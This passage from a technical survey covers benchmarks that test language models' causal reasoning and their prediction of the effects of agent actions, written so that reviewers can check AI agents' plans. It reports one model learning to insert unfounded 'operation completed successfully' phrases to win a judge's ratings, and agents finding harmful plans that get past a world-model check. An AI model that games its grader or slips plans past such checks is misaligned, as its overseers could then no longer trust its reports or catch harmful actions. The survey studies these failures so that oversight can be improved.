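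All 12 models worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed in judging whether the graph and the data were enough to answer the question. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating. Soil permeability, which the data don't record, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil erodes. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing who irrigates. We can use it to learn something about the farmers whose decision it changes, but without further assumptions it doesn't determine the average effect of irrigation on all fields, so a model asked about that average should abstain. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming they could identify an effect when the graph didn't support it, usually because of an instrument.

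GPT-6 Astra was best at these decisions. On the realistic exam's tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, it averaged 96% over three runs, while the other models scored between 59% and 81%. Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam. On the hard exam, Astra scored 90% and Fable was second with 85%. Models that got nearly all the answerable questions right still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

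The models also overstated their precision, with 95% intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred close to the true effect but was too narrow. Astra came only fourth on the hard exam's overall score, behind GLM 5.3, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because it overstated its precision. A reviewer can therefore trust a current model to read a causal graph from a clear description, but should check separately whether the data can answer the question and assume that the model's stated interval is too narrow.

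### Recalling published effects

He tested four models on 40 well-known findings from economics and social science. One was that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care led more parents to arrive late. He chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data, so the test measures how well models recall and use published results. He classed each finding as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, and asked about it ten times with each of five prompts.

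The overall accuracy of 79.6% combines two kinds of question. On 14 yes-or-no questions, the models were right 98.7% of the time, but "no" was the correct answer to at least 13 of them. On the other 26, the models had to say whether the policy increased the outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference, and they were right 69.3% of the time.

He argues that intuition is the main obstacle, because asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings but only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. However, averaged over all five prompts, accuracy on the three-way questions was 68.2% for obvious findings and 69% for counter-intuitive ones. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, answered 94.5% of the counter-intuitive questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for the older GPT-4.1. Newer models are therefore not generally weak on surprising effects,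 at least when the effects are famous.

Accuracy on the three-way questions fell more, from 72% to 34.2%, when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. An AI plan may similarly include an assurance that an action is harmless, so the reviewer should remove such statements before asking for a forecast.

He also found no relationship between how often a study was cited and the models' accuracy, which he takes as evidence that the models do not merely recite the results. This evidence is weak because all 40 studies were well known.

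Recalled associations can also override data. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same data on a drink's health effects under two different names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. The test covered two names and two true effects, and each model was right in two of the four cases, which is the average for random guessing. These models are old, but the design is easy to reuse. A reviewer can supply the same restart data twice, once with the action's real name and once with a neutral label, and compare the forecasts.

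### Finding out what an unfamiliar action does

Recall is useless in the main test by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*. Each task describes a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. The names and units are realistic, but the builders assigned each control's causal role at random. The model can run up to 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and then has to recommend a fix. The grader runs the fix on the hidden causal model and calculates

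benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

A fix passes if its benefit, meaning its improvement divided by that of the best fix, is at least 0.9. If output is 60 without a change and 90 with the best fix, a fix that raises it to 85 has a benefit of 25/30 = 0.83 and fails. The model must also explain the cause for full acceptance.

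GPT-6 Astra achieved full acceptance in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The test runs every experiment on the known mechanism, so Chen and colleagues could see where each investigation stopped. The table gives the percentage of systems in which a model reached each stage, in its first run:

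| Model | Tested a relevant control alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix also required. Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by not testing a control in the direction that helps. Confounded data can hide which direction that is. Astra found a working fix in 56% of the systems where the correlation pointed the wrong way, but in only 6% of systems with two independent causes and 6% of systems where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. No model did better on either of these last two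 kinds of system.

A simple script did almost as well as the best model, Astra. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested them in experiments and found a working fix in 51% of systems, compared with 53% for Astra. The script had an advantage because it kept all its data, while the models saw only their latest result and their own notes. Its success shows that correlations are useful for choosing which controls to test.

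In a second set of tasks, the model is told which effect to estimate or which decision to make, and has four turns to gather data and answer. The ranking changed completely on these tasks, with Opus 5.5 scoring 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% and Astra 77% when each used its best agent design. Gemini could answer a well-specified causal question but almost never repaired a system when it had to work out what to ask. A high score on a benchmark that supplies the question is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to investigate.

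*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study that uses existing data. Models are given descriptions of policies and asked how to estimate their effects, and their answers are compared with the designs in published papers. The main test uses 74 papers from 2025, out of 744 in total, to limit memorisation. The best unaided model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the published statistical method 49.3% of the time. Always choosing difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups, would have matched 57%, because 42 of the 74 papers used it. A low score doesn't always mean a bad proposal, since a design that differs from the published one may also be sound. The benchmark doesn't check whether models predict the effects correctly.

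A correct prediction doesn't show that a model has found the mechanism. In *CausaLab* (2026), agents study measurements from an invented laboratory and predict the resonance frequency of a crystal they have not measured. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time, but its reconstructed causal graphs scored only 0.471 out of 1. It may have relied on a pattern that held for the new crystal but can fail when someone intervenes.

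### Explanations without an answer key

Some what-if questions have no checkable answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of these. GPT-5.4 grades each answer by breaking it into causal steps, checking whether the text supports each one, and marking the whole answer against a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in the weak answers was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed consequence.

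These scores agree fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.83), but both the scores and the ratings measure whether an explanation is coherent and complete. Wang and colleagues state that their method doesn't establish what is true in the real world. An account of how restarts cause outages could have a well-supported chain of steps and still be wrong about the servers. The benchmark is more useful for finding gaps in a model's explanation than for deciding whether to believe its forecast.

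### What raises the scores

Code tools help models that can use them well. Du and colleagues tested ten models on 15 common errors in causal inference, first with only the raw data and then with the option to write analysis code. On questions about confounding and selection, GPT-4.1's score rose from 17% to 47% and o4-mini's from 41% to 62%. Mistral 7B's overall score fell from 14% to 8%, because much of its code failed.

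Models that could run code still had to work out what to calculate. With code, o4-mini scored 57% when the question gave the most guidance, such as naming the confounder, and 33% when it gave no hints. Newer models would probably score higher, but models also struggled to decide what to test in the repair tasks.

When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its full history instead of only its notes, its acceptance rate in the repair tasks rose from 41% to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.578 to 0.665 by dividing study design among several agents that propose, simulate and criticise.

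Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of its conditions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers differ, the model starts over. Reaching agreement took about four attempts on average. In tests on small open models, the check improved accuracy on two kinds of altered school mathematics problems, except for Qwen models on problems with irrelevant information added. There, the worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy more than the check raised it. Without those examples, the check helped Qwen models on both kinds. On altered programming problems, it helped Llama models but harmed others. It made little difference on the original mathematics problems.

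Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that has learned the first server company's log could predict an outage risk of 0.283 with a restart, 0.070 without one, and 0.283 again when the restart is put back. It would pass the check even though both risks are wrong. Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a training reward, and had to stop training early because a model can learn to repeat its first answer.

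Training on worked causal problems produces larger gains. Dai and colleagues trained three small models on 66,603 questions written as formulas, program code or stories. On new questions of the same types, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 72% for association, from 36% to 68% for intervention and from 17% to 43% for counterfactuals. After training, it scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini at all three levels. On seven existing benchmarks, including CLadder and Corr2Cause, the trained models did 8.1% better on average than models trained on earlier causal datasets.

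*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has language models write causal simulators as computer programs, one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any intervention or counterfactual question about it. The variables have meaningless names, and a model trained on these questions must predict every variable the program computes, so it can't succeed by guessing one. This training improved performance on medical content absent from the training data, systems described in prose instead of code, and benchmarks built by other researchers. The trained models also outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked this training.

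The gains therefore carry over to new subjects and new wording, but mainly for the first of the three abilities, calculation. In CauSim, the prompt always contains the full mechanism, and Dai and colleagues' questions provide the graph and whatever probabilities the calculation requires. Dai and colleagues also found improvements on medical, legal and tabular tasks, but on those they measured whether a model's answer followed from its stated reasoning, not whether a predicted effect was correct. A reviewer who has the mechanism of a restart can run it as a program, without a language model. Forecasts of new trials, like those Vivalt collected, could be used to test whether such training helps when the mechanism is unknown.

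## Testing predictions of state changes in text, code and web environments

In software, testers can check a predicted effect by running the action. They give a model the earlier actions and responses from a session, along with one further action, and the model predicts the environment's next response. The testers then run the action in the real environment, or in a fixed copy of it, and compare the actual response with the prediction.

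Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBEBENCH*, give an example from a text game:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| History | Earlier turns set a limit on crafting and use it up |
| Action | Craft another charge for the banana |
| Real response | "banana is full; crafting quota exceeded" |
| Prediction by Qwen 3.8 Max | "Crafted one charge for banana (2/2)" |

The prediction would be plausible to someone who saw only the action, but it is wrong because of a limit set eleven turns earlier. Of the 20 models tested, 13 took that limit into account.

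*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes an early test from 2024 in which prompted models of the GPT-4 era were unreliable simulators of text games. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment made by itself.

Training on recorded sessions made predictions much more accurate. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on tens of thousands of sessions of GPT-4o acting in the environments. A 7-billion-parameter model then predicted the exact next state 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a household game, and 79.1% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three worked examples in its prompt, was correct 77.0% and 56.7% of the time. WebShop is harder to predict because a search can return many different products, and the session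 history doesn't determine which.

### Why similar wording is a poor measure

Requiring an exact match is strict, since a harmless rewording counts as an error. Measuring how many words two descriptions share is too lenient. *MEMWM* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen with a clean mug on the countertop and an apple inside the fridge. If a model swaps the two objects, its description uses exactly the same words as the correct one, so it gets a perfect overlap score even though both objects are in the wrong place.

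Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested several measures on altered WebShop pages. One alteration removed content that didn't matter to the agent, and the other removed the product it was about to choose. A good measure should give the first page the higher score:

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Target product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.803 | 0.961 |
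| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Agreement between the agent's actions | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three measures get the order wrong because removing one product leaves most of the page intact. Behaviour consistency, which Huang and colleagues propose, instead measures whether an agent would be as likely to make the same decision on the predicted page. A fixed language model computes ℓ, the average log probability per token of the action that the agent actually took next, once for the predicted page and once for the real one. The score is

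exp(−|ℓ_predicted − ℓ_real|)

If ℓ is −0.2 on the real page and −2.5 on the predicted one, the score is exp(−2.3) = 0.10. Because the score uses the absolute difference, it also falls if the predicted page makes the action more obvious than the real page does.

This measure suits a simulator for training or testing agents, but it can miss damage that matters to someone approving a plan. Suppose an agent deletes old customer records, which breaks a monthly report that the agent never opens. The agent's next action is the same whether or not the predicted state includes the broken report, so a prediction that omits the damage can get a perfect score.

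*MEMWM* instead extracts facts from both descriptions, such as where objects are or what products cost, and compares them. This can catch a wrong fact that wouldn't affect the agent's next step, if someone has included that kind of fact in the comparison.

### GlobeBench

GlobeBench, which Saban and colleagues released in October 2026, has 1,632 tasks in code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. They score the whole predicted response, so one wrong value fails the task. A program compares each prediction with the result of running the action, and a language model judges only the answers that the program can't settle.

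GPT-6 Astra did best with a success rate of 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. No model solved 631 of the tasks.

The scores of four Claude models are hard to interpret because Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the tasks, and refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the tasks and still came third with 26.4%. It passed 44.9% of the rest, but these may have been easier than average, so that figure isn't comparable with Astra's. Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a simulator, which is useless if it doesn't answer, but it makes the scores a poor measure of the models' knowledge.

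Saban and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how far an action's effects reach. Averaged over all 20 models, success was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed things that it did not name. For some tasks, they measured the reach by comparing the state before and after the action. For others, they assigned it according to how they had generated the task:

| What the action changes | All tasks | Success | Tasks with measured reach | Success |
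|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 552 | 43.5% | 552 | 43.5% |
| One thing it names | 33 | 27.1% | 18 | 49.2% |
| Several things it names | 59 | 27.5% | 44 | 36.9% |
| Also things it doesn't name | 977 | 5.1% | 24 | 51.9% |

The last row shows that the 5.1% does not measure how often models miss side effects. Of the 977 tasks, 945 are synthetic audits, in which a long generated session ends with a request for a detailed report on many earlier changes. In the 24 tasks with a measured effect on something unnamed, the models succeeded about half the time. Five of the programs that generated tasks produced both tasks in which the action had unnamed effects and tasks in which it changed nothing. Within these programs, success was 12 percentage points higher on the tasks with unnamed effects.

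The audits are hard partly because every value in a long report has to be right. In one audit, GPT-5.5 failed because two of its 90 values were each off by 1. If a model gets each value right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, it gets all 90 right only 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time.

The distance between the final action and the information it depends on does not explain the failures either. Success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the relevant event was more than 40 turns back, but the gap disappeared among tasks from the same generating program. That comparison includes few distances beyond 300 turns, so it can't rule out an effect of distance in the longest audits.

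A group of 32 tasks tests side effects more directly. In most of them, an action changes something, and the model has to predict what a later check of another affected part of the system will show. The average success rate was 38%, and Astra passed 26 of the 32. Some failures were refusals or small calculation errors, so models overlooked an effect altogether less than 62% of the time.

### Effects that a plan does not mention

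Side effects matter most to a reviewer because a plan usually states its intended effects. A reviewer who reads that an agent will delete old customer records already knows the records will be gone, but needs a forecast to learn that the monthly report will fail. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues similarly that an agent about to run a database migration needs to predict the migration's indirect effects. In the system it describes, a planner rejects an action if the predicted states violate a safety condition on something downstream, so an action passes if the model wrongly predicts that nothing downstream will change.

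Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to predict changes that a plan doesn't mention. Suppose an action changes four of the 100 values in a system, and the plan states three of those changes. A model that copies the three changes and predicts no others gets 99 values right, but it misses the only change that a reviewer who had read the plan wouldn't already know about.

A missed side effect is also hard to spot in the prediction, because the old value looks normal. In one group of audits, Grok 4.6 often failed to carry an update forward. Of its wrong values for resources, 31% were earlier true values of the same resource, compared with about 7% expected by chance.

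The response to an agent's command may not reveal side effects, since many commands return only a short confirmation. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which has 400 tasks from 167 environments, therefore scores the returned text and the change in state separately. In organisations, the agent also cannot see some of the affected systems. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which language models often failed to predict hidden chains of side effects in such settings.

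A reviewer can ask about these effects directly by listing the reports and services that read the records and asking what state each will be in after the deletion. This resembles the 32 side-effect tasks, but it works only for dependencies the reviewer knows about.

### Web pages, terminals and programs

An action on a web page typically changes only a few of its elements, so some researchers train models to describe the change instead of the whole page. These descriptions are also easier for a reviewer to read. However, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Gu and colleagues found that predictions in this form got worse fastest as plans became longer.

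A model can predict what a program will print without running it. *MLE-World* (2026) does this for machine-learning programs. Its training data include failed runs, because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. A language model can also write the simulator as a program, which then applies its rules exactly, though those rules may be wrong.

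The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single model that predicts how terminals, code repositories, websites, phones and three other kinds of environment respond. The team trained it on more than 10 million sessions and built a test, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 recorded responses. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

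The extra training raised the larger version's score from the base model's 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions. The test deliberately accepts any plausible answer about facts that a model couldn't know, such as the contents of a file that was on the machine before the session began. This is fair to the model, but a high score doesn't mean that a reviewer can rely on its predictions about what is on a particular machine.

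Using a language model as a judge also caused a problem in training. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised its ratings without making the predictions more accurate. The team added automatic checks and narrowed what the judge could reward to counter this. Unfounded reports of success are particularly harmful when a model's predictions help decide whether to approve actions.

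On GlobeBench, the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.5% of the tasks and scored below the median general-purpose model on 14 of the 19 skills tested. GlobeBench counts a prediction as failed if it contains a wrong value, even if a judge rates the prediction as good.

### From one step to a whole plan

Each GlobeBench task covers one step after a correct history. To forecast a plan, a model has to produce a rollout, in which each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. If the model is right at each step with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, it gets ten steps right with probability

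0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

or about 60%. For 20 steps, the figure is 36%.

However, errors are not independent, partly because some plans are harder than others. If the model predicts each step with 99% accuracy in half of all plans and 91% accuracy in the other half, its average accuracy is still 95%, but it gets all ten steps right in 90% of the easier plans and 39% of the harder ones. Errors also cause further errors in a rollout, because later predictions start from a wrong state. The 95% would normally come from tests that use real histories, so it would not include this effect.

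Many of a world model's prediction errors don't affect whether an agent's actions succeed. Li and colleagues tested this by having agents act inside the world model from *From Word to World* and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. WebShop sessions last about ten steps, so 79% accuracy per step would leave only about 10% of rollouts free of errors if the errors were independent. Yet the replayed actions succeeded about two thirds as often as agents acting in the real shop from the start. In the household game, they succeeded 96% as often.

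For GPT-4o in WebShop, this ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the rollout began with real search results. A reviewer can likewise have the agent read the current settings and files before the forecast, because reading them usually changes nothing.

The ratio can be misleadingly high because the replayed actions may succeed on different tasks from those the agent solved directly. Huang and colleagues therefore count how many of the directly solved tasks the replay also solves. In one WebShop comparison, GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded on slightly more tasks overall (a ratio of 1.05) but on only 84% of the tasks it had solved directly.

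Huang and colleagues also used behaviour consistency as a training reward. In WebShop, this raised the share of preserved successes for the agent Qwen3-8B from 0.345 to 0.483. This is a gain of four tasks, since the agent had solved only 29 directly, and the researchers trained each version only once. More convincingly, the share rose in 13 of 16 comparisons across agents, environments and base models, and did not change in the other three.

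The results also show that a simulator can be easier than the real environment. In TextWorld, a text adventure, the agent Qwen3-32B solved every task inside one world model, but its actions solved only 49% of them when replayed in the real game. A much smaller agent solved 85 of 200 tasks in the simulation and none in the real game. Behaviour-consistency training reduced these false successes to 19.

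Overoptimism is more dangerous when an agent uses the world model to choose its plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of harmful plans and its errors are independent. If an agent tries 20 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reviewer should ask how many plans the agent discarded before submitting one, and preferably check the submitted plan with a different model.

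Li and colleagues tested a simple form of approval in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and the agent can't undo it. The agent first simulated the purchase and bought the product only if the model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. More checks did not reliably help, and GPT-5's success rate was 51.5% with up to 50. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) adds that even a reliable prediction may not change an agent's decision as intended. A world model's accuracy and the safety of the agent that consults it therefore need separate tests.

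### Which errors these tests can detect

A model can make a wrong prediction because it has lost track of the current state, because it doesn't know a rule, or because it learned a confounded relationship. GlobeBench is best at detecting the first kind of error. In one of its audits, sponsors vote on requests to change a resource. The rules at the start of the session give sponsor number p a vote with the weight

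1 + ((c + 17p + 429) mod 5)

where c is a property of the resource and "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. The session sets or changes c 49 times without ever displaying it. Its final value is 89, so sponsor 2's vote has a weight of 1 + (552 mod 5) = 3. Grok 4.6 believed that c was 262, which gives 1 + (725 mod 5) = 1. It had applied the rule correctly to the wrong state. The same mistake led it to report that the resource was suspended, and so to predict that the system would deny a request that it in fact allowed.

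This was typical of the 76 audits of this kind. Grok had the right value of c for 4% of the requests, while Astra had it for 84%. Grok's weights followed correctly from its own value for 75% of the requests.

Errors caused by missing rules are harder to isolate. Saban and colleagues kept only tasks in which the visible history contains the information needed for the answer, so GlobeBench rarely tests the undocumented behavior of a particular system, though models still need general knowledge, such as what a database command does. AgentWorldBench uses responses from real software, but its ratings don't separate errors caused by an unknown rule from those caused by an unknown fact.

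A memory can help a model with both rules and states. *MEMWM* retrieves stored rules, earlier states and facts that the model often gets wrong, and adds them to the prompt. The paper reports that memory-augmented training improved factual accuracy by up to 206%, but most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In the most improved case, the score rose from 0.286 to 0.848 with reinforcement learning alone and to 0.876 with memory added. Memory helped most in WebShop, where it raised scores by 0.07 to 0.175.

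These benchmarks mostly can't detect confounding, because no cause is hidden when the history contains everything that determines the result. Saban and colleagues would have discarded a task based on the first server company unless it revealed whether the server had a fault. A model could therefore pass every task even if it puts the risk of an outage after a restart at 0.283 when it isn't told whether the server has a fault.

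AgentWorldBench leaves some facts hidden, but its actions come from recorded sessions, and the model doesn't see the agents' reasoning. If an agent tries to open a file because its user mentioned it, the attempt is evidence that the file exists. A model that treats attempts to open files as evidence that they exist will do well on such sessions but make mistakes when an agent guesses file names.

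In 89 GlobeBench tasks, a program broke this link between the action and what the agent knew by replacing a name in the final action with a plausible name for something that doesn't exist. These are among 112 tasks about whether an action should fail. Astra passed 104 of the 112 and the median general-purpose model about 61, while Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned from recorded sessions, passed 11. Qwen-AgentWorld's low score would be expected if it assumes that any named file exists, but it may instead have predicted the wrong error message. Overall, the 20 models predicted success in only 6.6% of their attempts at tasks that should end in an error.

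Testers can reset software as often as they like, so they could test for confounding directly. They could set up 1,000 copies of a server, put the fault in 200 of them at random, and give the model a history that doesn't mention the fault. The model would have to state the probability of an outage after a restart, instead of a single next state as in these benchmarks. The testers would then restart all 1,000 servers. With the first company's risks, about 96 would go down, while a model that had learned from the engineers' log would predict 283.

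## Combining a few experiments with many observations

Testers can restart 1,000 copies of a server, but experiments on live servers are expensive, so a company usually has data from a small trial and a large observational log. Data fusion means combining experimental and observational data in one estimate or model.

In the first server company's log of 10,000 incidents, restarts appear to raise the risk of an outage by 21.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. Suppose the company also runs a trial in which a coin toss assigns 200 servers to a restart and 200 to no restart. On average, the trial would show the true effect, a fall of 10.4 points, with a standard error of

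√(0.096 × 0.904 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. The usual way to combine two estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error. The log then gets 93.4% of the weight:

0.934 × 21.3 + 0.066 × (−10.4) = 19.2

The combined estimate is a rise of 19 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 21. It is almost as wrong as the estimate from the log alone, because standard errors measure chance variation and not bias. The trial would need more than 5,800 incidents per arm for the weighted average to have the right sign, and a longer log would raise that number.

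### Giving the log less weight

One remedy is to pool the data only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two estimates. Here they differ by 31.7 points, or almost nine standard errors, so the company wouldn't pool them. But *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024), a review of such methods, warns that the test often misses the bias when the trial is small. With ten incidents per arm, 31.7 points would be only two standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about half the time.

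Another remedy is to choose the weight that minimises the expected squared error, bias included. For independent estimates, the log's weight is

λ = V_trial / (δ² + V_trial + V_log)

where V is the squared standard error and δ is the log's bias. For the servers, λ is 12.3 / (1,004 + 12.3 + 0.9) = 0.012. The combined estimate is a fall of 10.0 points, and its expected squared error is only about 1% lower than the trial's. The log does no damage, but it is also nearly useless. In practice, nobody knows δ, so analysts use the observed difference between the two estimates, which contains the trial's own noise. The review cites a proof that the squared error could then be up to 2.25 times that of the trial alone.

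The same statisticians propose a more general version in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024). It raises the likelihood of the observational data to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ L_trial(θ) × L_log(θ)^η × prior(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, including the effect. Setting η to 0 ignores the log, and setting it to 1 counts a logged incident as much as one from the trial. To choose η, the method fits the model with a range of values and keeps the value that gives the best predictions for trial cases left out of the fit.

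Even a small η can give the log too much weight. In the server example, η = 0.08 would give an estimated rise of 6 points, because 8% of the log is still 800 incidents, twice as many as in the trial. The method should choose a much lower value here, since the trial results so clearly contradict the log.

In simulations with 500 trial participants and 1,000 observed people, the chosen η fell as confounding grew:

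| Strength of confounding | Average η | Reduction in mean squared error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 26% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 14% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1% | 93% |

The intervals were least reliable at moderate confounding, where the bias is large enough to matter but hard to detect in a trial of this size. At the highest level of confounding, the chance of detecting the effect was 72%, up from 57% for the trial alone, although the squared error had barely changed. Bias probably accounts for some of that gain, because the simulated confounder pushed the estimate in the same direction as the true effect. Lin and colleagues prove that η goes to zero as the datasets grow if the bias stays fixed, but they have no guarantee for the intervals.

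### Learning the bias and subtracting it

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use the trial to learn how the log's bias depends on the situation x. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate d(x) from the log, the difference in outage risk between restarted and other servers in situation x.
2. Turn each trial incident into a noisy measurement of the effect. With a coin toss, this is 2y for a restarted server and −2y for any other, where y is 1 if there was an outage and 0 if not. These values average to the true effect.
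3. Fit a simple function c(x), such as a straight line, to the gap between these measurements and d(x). The corrected effect is d(x) + c(x).

Suppose half of the incidents involve database servers and half involve web servers, and the log shows rises of 25.3 and 17.3 points respectively. If the bias is the same for both, c is −31.7, and the corrected effects are falls of 6.4 and 14.4 points. Their average is the trial's estimate, with the trial's standard error, so the log adds nothing to the estimate of the overall effect. It does give a more precise estimate of the difference between the two types, which is 8 points. The standard error of this difference is about 2 points when estimated from the log, compared with about 7 from the trial.

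The difference is right only if the bias is equal for both types. If engineers recognise a failing database more easily than a failing web server, part of the 8 points is confounding. The company could let c differ between the types, but then each corrected effect would equal the trial's noisy estimate for that type, and the log would again be useless. Lin and colleagues' review reports a similar result, a theorem that a related method gains nothing if the bias can vary in every way that the effect can. The log therefore helps only if the bias has a simpler form than the effect, which the company can't check from the log. The method also assumes that, in any given situation, a restart has the same effect in the trial as in the log.

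### Using the log only for prediction

Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, avoid assumptions about the bias by giving the log a smaller role. They train a model on the log that predicts the outcome q(x, a) of action a in situation x. They then compute a score for each trial incident:

q(x, 1) − q(x, 0) + (A/e)(y − q(x, 1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(y − q(x, 0))

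A is 1 for a restart and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of a restart in the trial. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the effect no matter how wrong q is.

A coin toss makes it easy to see why. With e = 1/2, the score of a restarted server simplifies to 2y − [q(x, 1) + q(x, 0)], and the score of any other server is the same expression with the opposite sign. Whatever the model predicts, the trial subtracts it from about half of the incidents and adds it to the other half, so it cancels on average. With the log's confounded risks of 0.283 and 0.070, the expected score is

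½(2 × 0.096 − 0.353) − ½(2 × 0.20 − 0.353) = −0.104

Predictions reduce the noise in the scores only if they distinguish incidents that are likely to end in an outage from those that aren't. The log's two overall risks are the same for every incident, so they leave the standard error at 3.5 points. Even a model that could identify which servers had the hidden fault would reduce the standard error only to 2.7 points, which is equivalent to running a trial with 70% more incidents.

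Jung and Yang also use the log to correct for chance differences between the situations in the trial and those in the log. Let g(x) be the effect that the log's model predicts in situation x. If the trial happened to include too many busy servers, the average of g in the trial will differ from its average in the log, and the method adds a fraction of this difference to the estimate. The expected difference is zero only if both sources cover the same mix of situations or the log is reweighted to match the trial. Incorrect weights bias the estimate. The correction also helps little unless the effect varies a lot between situations. In the paper's experiments, the error with this correction alone was 0.95 to 1.07 times that of the trial.

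The experiments covered 45 settings, with trials of 300 to 3,000 people and 15,000 confounded observations. The full method's mean squared error was 0.40 to 1.00 times that of the trial alone. It roughly halved the error in the smallest trials, as doubling their size would, but often barely reduced it in the largest. Simply pooling the data gave errors 8.6 to 184 times as large. For estimating how the effect varies between situations, Jung and Yang's methods had 0.53 to 0.67 times the error of the trial alone. In the main comparison, a method modelled on that of Kallus and colleagues had 0.90 to 1.30 times this error, because the simulated bias didn't have the form it assumed.

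All the outcomes were simulated, but the lack of bias comes from the randomisation, not the simulation. The predictions could therefore also come from a language model that has read reports of similar trials, without adding bias. This protection against bias also means that the log can never supply an effect that the trial did not measure.

### One hidden state for two kinds of data

A world model has to predict what follows a series of actions, and hidden conditions may have influenced the logged action at every step. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, consider an agent that has many recordings of another agent with private information and a few episodes of its own. They fit a single model to both, with a latent state s that nobody recorded. For a single step, the model is

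recordings: P(a, y) = Σ_s P(s) P(a | s) P(y | s, a)

own episodes: P(y | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(y | s, a)

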